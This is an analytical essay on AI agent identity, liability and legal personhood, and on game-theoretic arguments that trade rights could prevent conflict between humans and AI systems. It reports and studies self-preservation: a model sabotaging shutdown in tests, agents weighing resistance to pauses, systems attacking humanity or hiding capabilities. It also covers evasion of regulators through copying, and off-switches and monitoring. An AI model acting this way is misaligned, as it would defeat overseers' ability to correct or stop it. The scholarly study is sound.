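A court first needs to know which agent acted and who sent it. Until then, it can't begin to ask whether anyone was negligent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets a Claude agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defense contractor's routers. The agent that approved the connection identified itself as a particular build of Claude, which nobody admits to running, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

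Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the link between an agent's action and a responsible human. Banks establish something similar when they check who their customers are. Establishing the link is harder with agents because anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide it, and because starting a new copy of a program is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Thick identity means knowing which pieces of software make up one agent with one set of goals. A court needs this to penalize the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent with a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing only Walmart would do little to deter the employee, whose managers don't know what he is planning. Owners of AI agents often don't know what their agents are planning either, since watching every decision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

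Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna takes the blame whenever Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The court should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, though they look the same in both.

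Copies of an AI system could be like either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The models may have cared about their copies, but being told that they would never run again could have had the same effect on a model that cared only about itself.

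An agent may also complicate matters by combining models from several companies, or by changing its model and memories until nothing of the original is left. Since no one can reliably read an agent's goals from its code, a court would have to infer them from what the agent does.

Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company, the A-corp, that humans own and AI systems run. The owners' names would be public. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and only actions carrying the certificate would bind the company. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass limited permissions to other systems.

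This establishes thin identity directly. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest rather than a test of what counts as one agent. The managing AI needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Managers that choose badly will lose those resources, and their companies will fail. Each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with one set of assets, which a court could threaten to take. Hendrycks feared this kind of selection, but here it would make agents easier to deter.

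A certificate identifies an agent that signs a contract or moves money, but an agent can break into a router without one. The A-corp would help in the FBI's case only if agents had to present a certificate to rent the computers they run on. Arbel and colleagues do suggest legal mandates at such chokepoints. The incentives they describe also don't stop one set of goals from controlling many A-corps. They write that their proposal can govern agents that care about their copies as long as the copies are in the same A-corp, but an agent that wanted to protect its assets would have good reason to put its copies in different ones.

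A simpler option is to register agents the way states register companies. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm has to register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts, which makes others more willing to contract with it. No such system exists for AI agents. One of their suggestions is to require any agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company who is liable for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and the ordinary law of agency covers only what an agent had actual or apparent authority to do. Neither rule fits well when an AI agent's instruction is to make $1 million. With registration, a court would know whom to summon, but legislators would still have to decide what that person or company is liable for.

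### An agent with $10,000

Suppose an AI agent is a legal person that holds $10,000, and it causes $1 million of harm. The victims can recover only 1% of their losses, and the agent also had little reason to prevent the harm.

Say a safety check costs $5,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of this accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth the money. But the agent can never lose more than its $10,000, so the check saves it only 1 percent of that, or $100. It will skip the check. In general, a precaution is worth this much to the agent:

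reduction in the probability of harm × the harm or the agent's assets, whichever is smaller.

Deliberate wrongdoing is just as hard to deter, because the necessary penalty may be more than the agent can pay. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Human owners can be judgment-proof too, but an owner of software can more easily divide its money among a hundred agents, leaving each with only a hundredth of it to pay a judgment. In the paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when anyone would still have enough reason to take care.

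If an owner with $1 million and 100 agents puts them all in one company, the victim of a $1 million accident can collect the whole amount. If each agent has its own company with $10,000, the victim can collect only $10,000, and the other 99 companies carry on. With five agents in each company, the victim can still collect only $50,000. As Zucca argues, splitting agents up this way weakens capital rules that apply to each company separately. A minimum of $1 million per company would discourage splitting, but it would also exclude most small businesses.

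Zucca is also concerned that many agents run on the same model. Suppose each of the 100 agents has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $1 million of harm. If the accidents are independent, an average of one happens each year, and a shared fund of $4 million, or $40,000 per agent, could pay every claim in all but about three years in a thousand. Now suppose the accidents all come from one defect in the shared model. The expected harm is the same, but nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year the claims total $100 million, of which the fund can pay only 4 percent.

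Individual users can't do much about such a defect, so the developer's incentive matters most. Zucca finds that developers would have to bear nearly all of the loss that users cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe their safety work. Under current rules, developers bear only a small fraction.

Insurance regulators often require enough capital to stay solvent with 99.5 percent probability over a year. A company could meet that standard while holding no capital against a shared defect that has a 0.4 percent chance of striking in a given year, and fixing the defect would not lower its capital requirement. Zucca would instead add up liability across all the entities that one owner controls, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

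How much of the loss developers should bear depends on the assumptions of Zucca's model, but the problem of splitting arises whenever companies are cheap to set up and have limited liability.

### A record worth keeping

An agent with little money might still have a good reputation to lose, as the Maghribi traders did. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a good record can discourage an agent from misconduct. Under some conditions, that risk can also make the agent better off accepting a temporary pause than resisting one.

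Suppose an agent's record will bring it 100 units of future business, and the authorities order a pause. If the agent resists, there is a 30 percent chance that they catch it and cancel the record, so resisting is worth 70 on average. If a short pause costs the agent a tenth of its business, accepting is worth 90, and the agent should accept. Two changes can reverse this:

- If the pause has no end date and the agent expects to lose half its business, accepting is worth only 50.
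- If there is a 25 percent chance that someone wrongly destroys the record during the short pause, accepting is worth about 68, slightly less than resisting.

Kaal thinks it matters who can stop an agent's record from being destroyed, whether by mistake or by someone who would benefit from its loss. An enforcer that pauses agents carelessly gives the next agent a reason to resist.

The argument assumes that most of what the agent wants can wait. An agent with a deadline tonight may lose everything from even a short pause. The argument also assumes that the agent can weigh such consequences, and the experiments with penalties suggest that some agents don't.

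A court can deter an agent by threatening to cancel its record, but it can't give the record to the victim as it could money, so the victim remains uncompensated, as with the fine in the sale example. The threat also works only if customers use the record, which the agents in Tewolde and colleagues' games did badly.

The record also has to be hard to replace or fake. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their histories. They cite a model of agents that can manipulate their records, in which cooperation always breaks down if the agents live for a long time but sometimes occurs if they have medium-length lives. They ask whether one accidental breach should put an agent on a permanent blacklist. Kaal's reasoning suggests it should not, because a blacklisted agent, like a Maghribi trader with a bad name, would have little left to lose.

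### Three ways to assign the bill

Legislators could respond to these problems by making the owner liable, requiring the owner to register and insure the agent, or making the agent a legal person.

| Design | Who pays the victim | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable owner | The owner | The owner can change the agent or switch it off | The owner may be poor, hard to find or not legally at fault |
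| Registered and insured agent | An insurer, up to the policy limit | Victims get paid even if the owner is poor | One defect can bankrupt the insurer, and some agents will be unregistered |
| Agent as a legal person | The agent, up to what it holds | The court can take assets that the agent wants to keep | Owners can divide assets among many agents |

Owner liability is closest to current law and works well when a solvent owner could have prevented the harm, but poorly when a criminal hijacks someone's agent. McCullagh finds that developers and users are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for example through weak security, so the victim may have nobody to sue except the hacker. McCullagh thinks this is a reason to consider strict liability, which applies even without fault, or compulsory insurance.

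Insurance can also restore the incentive that the agent with $10,000 lacked. To cover a 2 percent chance of $1 million in harm, an insurer has to charge about $20,000 a year, plus its expenses. With the safety check, the risk is 1 percent and the premium is about $10,000. The $5,000 check therefore saves the agent's owner $10,000 in premiums, if the insurer can verify that it is done. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same either way, and the owner again has no financial reason to pay for the check.

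A shared defect would still be a serious problem, because an insurer that collected $10,000 from each of 100 agents would have only $1 million to cover $100 million in claims. Compulsory insurance would probably have to be combined with Zucca's rule that developers pay for defects in their models. With that addition, it seems the best of the three designs for agents that have owners.

Delaware's proposal is the most developed version of the third design. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, that an AI agent would manage from day to day. It could hold property, incur debts, and sue and be sued. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately funded, and would be liable for its debts only after failing to do so or after using it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The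 trial would exclude banking and end after 30 months. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state who would help run the trial, and that Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind it.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), contains some real protections. An applicant must prove that both it and the AIC have adequate capital, open its records to audit, and swear that it can terminate the agent. But the applicant must be a Delaware entity, and the bill's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so every AIC would belong to another company. The application must name an individual, but only as a point of contact.

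A committee that reviews each application could refuse an owner who wanted a hundred thinly funded AICs, but a permanent law that let anyone form one online would remove that safeguard. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) concludes that neither practical benefits nor moral claims yet justify legal personality for AI systems. At least the practical part of that conclusion seems right, because when an AIC has a solvent owner, its main effect is to limit what the owner has to pay.

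### Companies with nobody to imprison

Neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, object to personhood on broader grounds. They argue that AI systems do not deserve the rights of natural persons because current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and any consciousness they did have would not be of the right kind. They also argue that it would be disastrous to give AI systems the legal status that companies have, which does not require consciousness.

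Their main concern is machine corporations, their term for companies run by software. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes their argument that the executives of an ordinary company have to consider prison as well as fines, while a machine corporation can only be fined or dissolved, so it can treat lawbreaking as a business expense. Proving criminal intent would also be difficult, because the evidence might be spread over millions of pages of an agent's reasoning, possibly in a form that people can't read.

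Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of these companies registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States and Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. This is the problem of Anna and Betty on a larger scale, with Zucca's thin funding added. State bans on AI personhood would not help much, because each company is legally an ordinary company.

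They also fear that limited rights would lead to wider ones. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, notes that companies can already spend money to influence elections, so an AI system that ran a company could do the same. AI systems can also argue for their own rights, and if they ever got the vote, copies could soon outnumber human voters. This part of the argument is less certain. Companies have had legal personality for centuries without getting the vote, but they have gained the right to spend on elections, which lends Hoel's fear some support.

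As a remedy, they propose that every company should have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, they also want a national registry that ties each agent to a human supervisor, a ban on reasoning that people cannot read, and more liability for developers of opaque agents. They acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

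Some replies address only part of this problem. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. A legislature could let an AI-run company own a bank account but forbid it to fund a political campaign, though a court in the United States might object. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI system with a right to continued existence could lawfully be subject to a mandatory off-switch, if the switch suspended the system and stored its state instead of deleting it. People could then still stop a dangerous system that had rights, and Kaal thinks an agent might accept a reversible pause of this kind. But an off-switch wouldn't help a court trace assets through a thousand companies.

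The best reply comes from Arbel and colleagues' case for thick identity. A human in charge can't prevent what he can't foresee, and the more useful an agent is, the less he will know about its decisions. Threatening him with prison might make him cautious about which agents he uses, but it gives the agent no reason to behave unless it cares about him. If agents respond to incentives, the law loses a way to influence them when they own nothing it can take. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that a ban would drive such companies offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

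Both sides want public registration and an identifiable human behind every agent, but they disagree about whether that human must control the agent or only own the company it runs. A law could give both sides much of what they want by taking damages first from the assets the agent manages, and then from the owner and the developer. The agent would have something to lose, and the owner would gain nothing by splitting the agent's business into a hundred companies. People would deploy fewer agents if they had to bear these risks, but the alternative is to leave the risks with the victims.

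Companies moving offshore are a harder problem, because a company in the Marshall Islands can ignore a registry in Washington. But it would still need a place to keep its money and computers on which to run. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to cut such companies off from banks, and Arbel and colleagues would give companies access to US markets and computing power only if they follow the rules. Either measure could work as long as AI-run companies depend on banks and data centers that obey the law.

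## Whether trade would keep the peace between humans and AI systems

Fines, registries and bans from banking can restrain AI systems only if those systems would rather obey the law than fight it. Salib and Goldstein ask when that would be true of AI systems that plan far ahead, have different goals from people, and would have some chance, but no certainty, of defeating humanity. They argue that under today's law, such systems and humans would both have reason to attack each other. A right to trade could give both a better option.

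### Why both sides would attack

A developer owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it. If the system spends part of its effort on its own goals, the developer has good reason to do either, because a system closer to the developer's goals would earn more. The system can predict this, and it can achieve nothing once it is off. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with its owner. It therefore has a reason to disable everyone who might help the owner, which could mean most of humanity.

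Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A lone attacker gains because it takes what the other side would have used. Fighting also destroys things, so the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000 if one side attacks and to 2,000 if both do. But each side still gets more by attacking, 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 instead of 0 against an aggressive one, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma.

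The order of these numbers matters more than their sizes. If one side gained less than 3,000 by attacking alone, perhaps because victory would destroy most of what it wanted, two sides that trusted each other would stay at peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation could be like this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

Threats don't keep the peace between humans and AI systems, because an AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A contract not to fight doesn't either, because a breach could leave no court to enforce it.

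A law against deleting AI systems looks more promising. Suppose humans may put a system to work but may not destroy it, and an obedient system then gets 1,500 while humans get 3,500. Both do better than they otherwise would, since the system would get 1,000 from war and humans would get 3,000 by leaving it alone. However, this arrangement only divides the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a lone attack. If that figure were 3,999, no division could give the system more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Every unit the system receives also comes out of humans' share, so it has reason to doubt that they will respect its rights once doing so means giving up a lot.

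### What repeated trade adds

Both sides gain from a sale. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for time on someone's computers, and if either side cheated, the other could take the case to court. To trade this way, the system would need the rights of a legal person, including the right to sue people who rob or damage it.

Salib and Goldstein reuse the sale from their account of contract law, in which each side gets 3 if both perform. That is far less than the 5,000 a side would get by attacking at the start, but an attack can happen only once, while sales can be repeated. After 1,667 sales, each side has 5,001, so peace becomes the better choice for both.

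In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that trades for years and then attacks loses everything it earned from trade, because an attack at any point sets a player's total at the figure in the table. Their appendix applies the same rule to a game of three rounds. Each round of honest trade earns each side 4. A side that attacks alone ends with a total of 10, and if both attack, each ends with 2. Three rounds of honest trade earn 12, more than the 10 from attacking, so attacking a partner who trades is never worthwhile.

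The result reverses if attackers keep what they have earned. After two rounds of honest trade each side has 8, and a lone attacker in the last round would finish with 18 instead of 12, so both sides attack in the third round. Expecting this, each side does better by attacking in the second round, because a lone attack then brings its total to 14, while trading once more before the fight brings it to 10. By the same reasoning, both attack in the first round and each get 2.

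Whether attackers would keep their earnings depends on what they had bought. Money in a bank might not survive a war, but a disease that had been cured would stay cured, and an AI system that had spent its computing time on research would still have the results. For the goods that Salib and Goldstein mention most, the rule in their appendix seems to overstate the incentive to keep the peace.

A better defense is that nobody knows when trade will end. Without a known last round, neither side can reason backward from it, and according to a footnote in the article, cooperation emerges only in a game of this kind. The game in the appendix is not of this kind, because it has three rounds. In Daniel Filan's *44* (2025), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Salib agreed that if everyone can predict a war on some future date, they will reason backward from it and the war will start now.

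### How patient both sides must be

If trade might end at any time, later gains count for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave this discounting out of their calculation and write in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade comes out ahead. That is true only if both sides are extremely patient.

The article does not do this calculation. Suppose a gain in the next round is worth *d* times as much as the same gain now, where *d* reflects both impatience and the chance that trade will have ended by then. Endless trade is then worth 3 / (1 − *d*), by the same formula as for a buyer and seller who may deal again. This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6,000, and the total passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667, much as the footnote suggests. A chance of one in a thousand per round that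 trade will break down for good is enough to lower *d* to 0.999, where endless trade is worth only 3,000 and no number of extra rounds will bring it to 5,000.

The figure of 0.9994 depends on the arbitrary sizes of 3 and 5,000, but the underlying condition is general. Trade beats a lone attack if

gain from one round of trade / gain from attacking > 1 − *d*.

Suppose a year of trade brings an AI system 5 percent of what it could take by force. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year that a legislature will repeal its rights or that humans will have nothing left worth buying, it can expect about ten years of trade, worth half of what it could take by force, so it does better by attacking. Peace therefore depends heavily on how secure the system thinks its rights are.

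Growing gains from trade could make up for impatience. If *d* is 0.999 and the gain from trade rises by 0.05 percent each round, endless trade is worth about 5,994, compared with 3,000 without growth. Salib and Goldstein have some reason to expect growth, since capable AI systems would probably invent things that made everyone more productive.

But as each side grows richer, the other has more to steal. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become. Suppose instead that an attacker can also take half of what the other side has earned, which adds 1.5 to the reward each round. If *d* is 0.9997, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 10,000. The reward for attacking exceeds that after 3,334 rounds, and both sides can foresee this from the start. To keep the peace, the gains from trade would have to keep growing about as fast as the wealth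 an attacker could seize.

Salib told Filan that the model was meant to guide intuition, and that its lack of a discount rate was unrealistic. He hoped game theorists would build better models.

### When each side fears the other

Even if both sides are patient and trade is worth far more than 5,000, both may still attack. An AI system that is certain humans will attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. As Salib and Goldstein recognize, rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does.

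How much trust this takes depends on the value of trade. Call that value *T*, and let *p* be the probability that the other side will trade. Trading then brings *pT* on average, and attacking brings 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better if

*p* > 1,000 / (*T* − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade | Value to each side | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
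| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, trade becomes worth more than attacking at 1,667 rounds, but at that point even a small suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to start a war. Game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it is the better one against an opponent who seems equally likely to make either choice. Trade becomes risk-dominant only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds.

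Salib and Goldstein also state in their appendix that cooperation is risk-dominant, but their numbers there produce a tie. Against an opponent equally likely to trade or attack, trading yields either 12 or 0 and attacking yields either 10 or 2, so both average 6. The error matters little, because a fourth round would break the tie in favor of trade, and they expect real trade to last far longer.

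Some proponents of AI rights see law as a way to build the trust that peaceful trade requires. Humans who granted AI systems rights before the systems were strong enough to fight would give up the profit from owning them outright. Nobody would do that without meaning to cooperate, so the systems would have good reason to believe that humans meant to. It is harder to see how an AI system could reassure humans in return, since a weak system that planned to attack later would also behave well.

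Mistaken estimates of strength are another danger. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If each side instead believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from war, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such errors are likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and people cannot readily interpret how the systems work. He proposes better measurement. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems a general right to privacy, a right that could help them hide new capabilities.

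War can break out even when both sides accurately estimate their chances of winning, if one side is growing stronger. Suppose both sides know that the AI system's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 95 percent. War would then be worth 76 percent of all resources to the system and 4 percent to humans, so a peaceful bargain would leave humans with between 4 and 24 percent. Humans can expect 40 percent if they fight today. The system could promise to leave them 40 percent later, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger, which Goldstein calls a commitment problem.

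Trade could help here by increasing total wealth. If it made the world two thirds richer, a 24 percent share would be worth as much to humans as the 40 percent they could expect from fighting now. But if the AI system could push their share down to 4 percent, the world would have to become ten times as rich to make up for it. Salib and Goldstein are right that gains from trade make it easier to live with a rising power. How much easier depends on how soon humans became the weaker side and what bargain they could still get then.

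### What humans would have to sell

AI systems would at first want to buy things that people own, such as computers and electricity. But once whoever valued these things most owned them, there would be little left to trade, and humans would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein think people may stay better than AI systems at some tasks for longer than many expect, for example where robots are clumsy or training data is scarce. They don't expect this to last forever, so their argument depends on comparative advantage, the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else.

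In their example, a tax lawyer bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, even though she is twice as fast.

They then imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but controlling them takes computer chips it could use to find primes. People don't need those chips to live. If chips are its scarcest resource, the system may prefer to hire people and pay them with something that takes few chips to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

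Suppose a day of maintenance takes an AI system 10 chip-hours if it uses robots and 2 if it hires people, counting both their instructions and their pay. By hiring people, the system saves 8 chip-hours and people earn a living, even though the robots do better work.

The argument fails if the system is short of something people also need. Say energy is scarce, the robots use 5 units a day, and the workers need 20 to stay alive. Hiring people then wastes 15 units, and the system could use all 20 if they were gone. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let humans starve. They suggest that a very capable system might develop fusion power, which would make chips the scarce resource again. That might only postpone the problem, since a system that keeps building chips needs ever more electricity to run them.

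They also argue that human comparative advantage persists as AI systems become more capable. A system that finds primes faster gives up more primes for every hour it spends on other work, so it has more reason to hire people for that work. But this assumes that the system improves mainly at finding primes. If its robots improve too, and maintenance takes 1 chip-hour instead of 10, spending 2 chip-hours to hire people is a loss. The workers could accept lower pay, but they can't reduce the time the system spends explaining the job.

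Filan raised this problem with Salib. He suggested that server racks might become so delicate that telling a person which parts to touch with which broom would take more effort than doing the sweeping. He also pointed out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on. Salib agreed with both points. The theory implies only that both sides can gain at some price if there are no transaction costs.

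Salib thinks trade can keep the peace as long as both sides believe it might stay profitable indefinitely. Filan asked whether it would then be better not to investigate the question, in case the answer was discouraging. Salib thought that, on balance, people should want to know, because they could use the years of profitable trade to prepare, for instance by making an AI system's rights conditional on its accepting slower AI progress. But if research showed that human work would be worthless to AI systems within a decade, those systems would also learn roughly when their reason for peace would end.

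### Trade and peace among humans

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has kept the peace between human groups. Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) found that South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports had less violence between Hindus and Muslims centuries later. Muslim merchants had connections in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus could not easily copy or seize. This is good evidence that comparative advantage matters, but AI systems might be able to copy most of what humans can do for them.

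In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade before Israel's 2015 election. Those voters became more likely to support parties that favored the peace process. Random assignment makes this the strongest of the studies. But the voters seem mainly to have learned how much a conflict would cost their own economy. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the temptation that matters is to take the other side's wealth by force, which none of these voters could have done.

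John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *The Kantian Peace* (1999) looked at pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. Pairs that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes, after controlling for democracy and shared membership in international organizations.

Other studies have linked trade with more conflict or found that it has no effect. Katherine Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) found that between 1870 and 1938 countries with extensive trade ties were more likely to have military disputes. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny argued in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) that peace leads to trade and, after accounting for this, found no effect of trade on peace. According to Salib and Goldstein, a 1999 review by Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. That is a modest majority, and many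 of the studies use the same wars, so their results are not fully independent.

Studies of when trade fails to prevent war may be more relevant to AI. Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that trade's effect on peace depends on whether countries expect it to continue. Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 relied heavily on foreign goods and feared losing access to them. This fits the calculation with *d*, in which a partner that expects trade to end has reason to attack while it can.

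*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country with many suppliers loses less by fighting one of them. AI systems that could buy most of what they needed from each other would similarly lose little by fighting humans.

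As a more everyday example, Salib told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance but buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something. But in 1954, the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from an American fruit company. Guatemala went on exporting coffee, so trade can continue while the stronger partner decides who governs the weaker one.

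### Rights that make AI systems stronger

An AI system could spend its property on chips, research, weapons or political influence. It might use the rights that were supposed to keep it peaceful to become strong enough to act without anyone's permission. When a reader asked online whether such systems would soon own everything, Salib and Goldstein replied that it would depend on whether humans kept an advantage in producing something. They answer more fully in their article, where they sort AI systems by how powerful they are.

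Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference to low-power systems, because humans can control those anyway. High-power systems could defeat humanity with almost no losses and have nothing to gain from trade, so they would attack whether or not they had rights. Salib and Goldstein think rights matter for moderate-power systems, which pose a serious threat but could lose a war. They consider conflict with these systems practically assured without rights, so they argue that granting rights cannot make it more likely and would at worst delay it.

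Salib and Goldstein admit that delaying a conflict could leave humans worse off. Humans might have beaten a moderate-power system and then decided not to build another. If the system instead uses its property to become a high-power one, humans lose. Even so, Salib and Goldstein think that rights are more likely to reduce the overall risk than to increase it.

That conclusion depends on how likely war would be without rights. If war were certain and humans had an even chance of losing, the risk of defeat would be 50 percent. Rights would then be worth granting even if there were a 40 percent chance that the system would outgrow humans and attack. But if monitoring and other safeguards could hold the chance of war to 20 percent, the risk of defeat without rights would be 10 percent, and granting them would raise it to 40 percent. The payoffs in the conflict game imply that war is certain, but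 Salib and Goldstein chose those payoffs to illustrate the danger and did not base them on measurements.

Their treatment of low-power systems is also a little too convenient. They reply that a system that needed only money to become dangerous was never low-power, because it could already get money by persuading people to help it. This is largely a matter of definition, and a legislature would still have to decide about a particular system without knowing what it could do with a million dollars.

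Their practical answer is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have no right to improve or copy themselves freely. The law could bar them from increasing their own capabilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence, which would address one of Hoel and Aguirre's fears. AI systems might also have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

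Rights make such duties enforceable, because a system that owns things has something to lose. Salib compared such a system to Jeff Bezos, who presumably finds many regulations annoying but does not empty Amazon's accounts and flee to Russia, because access to American and European markets is worth more to him. Once a system has money, regulators can also punish a small violation with a small fine, instead of having to choose between shutting the system down and doing nothing.

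A penalty can take no more than everything the system has. Suppose that lawful trade is worth 10,000 to it, and that secretly becoming strong enough to take over would be worth 50,000. If regulators have probability *q* of catching and destroying a system that tries this, trying is worth 50,000 × (1 − *q*), so they would need to catch more than 80 percent of attempts to deter it. Salib and Goldstein sensibly propose to base penalties on how much a violation would help a system escape control, even if it has harmed nobody yet. But for the violations that matter most, no fine could be large enough, so deterrence would depend mainly on inspection.

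Humans could also make attacks less likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein point out that an emergency off-switch would not have to be perfectly reliable. In their conflict game, a switch that stopped 40 percent of attacks would reduce the average value of a lone attack to the AI system from 5,000 to 3,000. Endless trade would then be the AI system's better choice at any *d* above 0.999, rather than only above 0.9994. They also mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were losing a war. That would hurt AI systems more than people, who can manage with ordinary computers.

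However, an off-switch does not reduce humans' temptation to attack, and might increase it. If AI systems expect humans to use the switch as soon as trade becomes less profitable, they have more reason to disable it first. Peace requires a switch that can stop an attack but that humans will not use to take back what they have sold.

### More than two players

The people who would decide whether to respect AI systems' rights may not be the ones who benefit from trade. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took the property of those it convicted. According to the historian they quote, this drove out much of Portugal's commercial class and made foreigners reluctant to do business there. The country lost a great deal, but the Inquisition kept the money and used it to find more victims. A government or company could similarly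 gain by robbing AI systems, even if humanity as a whole would be better off trading with them.

Developers would have the most immediate reason to object, because it would be hard to profit from a system that could work for whomever it liked. Salib suggested to Filan that such a system might owe its developer 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until investors had earned a capped return, and acknowledged that this would make trade somewhat less attractive. If such a charge cut the system's gain from each sale by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4, endless trade would beat attack only if *d* were above 0.99952.

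Salib and Goldstein think it may be realistic to treat AI systems as a single player in the game. The first sufficiently capable system might discourage investment in others, and its copies might share its goals and act together. But several companies already sell models of similar ability, and their successors will not necessarily have the same goals.

With many AI systems, any one of them could break the peace. If each of 100 systems independently has a 1 percent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 63 percent. Humans might respond by taking away the rights of all of them. This risk would lower *d* even for peaceful systems, because they would expect trade to end sooner. However, a lone attacker would be weaker than all AI systems acting together, and the others might help humans stop it.

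Competition would also change trade. Rival AI systems would bid down the prices of vaccines and research, which would help human customers, but they would also compete for chips and electricity. Those that put all their income into growth could overtake those that spent some of it on human workers, much as Hendrycks expects selfish agents to spread. A model with one AI player leaves out these effects, along with a possible reason for hope, which is that AI systems with different goals would need protection from each other and might not want to set a precedent for taking property from its owners.

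## Whether many AI systems would protect property for their own sake

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AI systems keep the peace because humans have something to sell them, so the peace may end once human work is worthless. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2025) that AI systems would still have a reason to leave human property alone. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He expects people to end up living on income from land and shares without working. AI systems would lose no useful workers by robbing them, but the robbery would show that owners who can't defend themselves may lose everything, and each AI system would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next.

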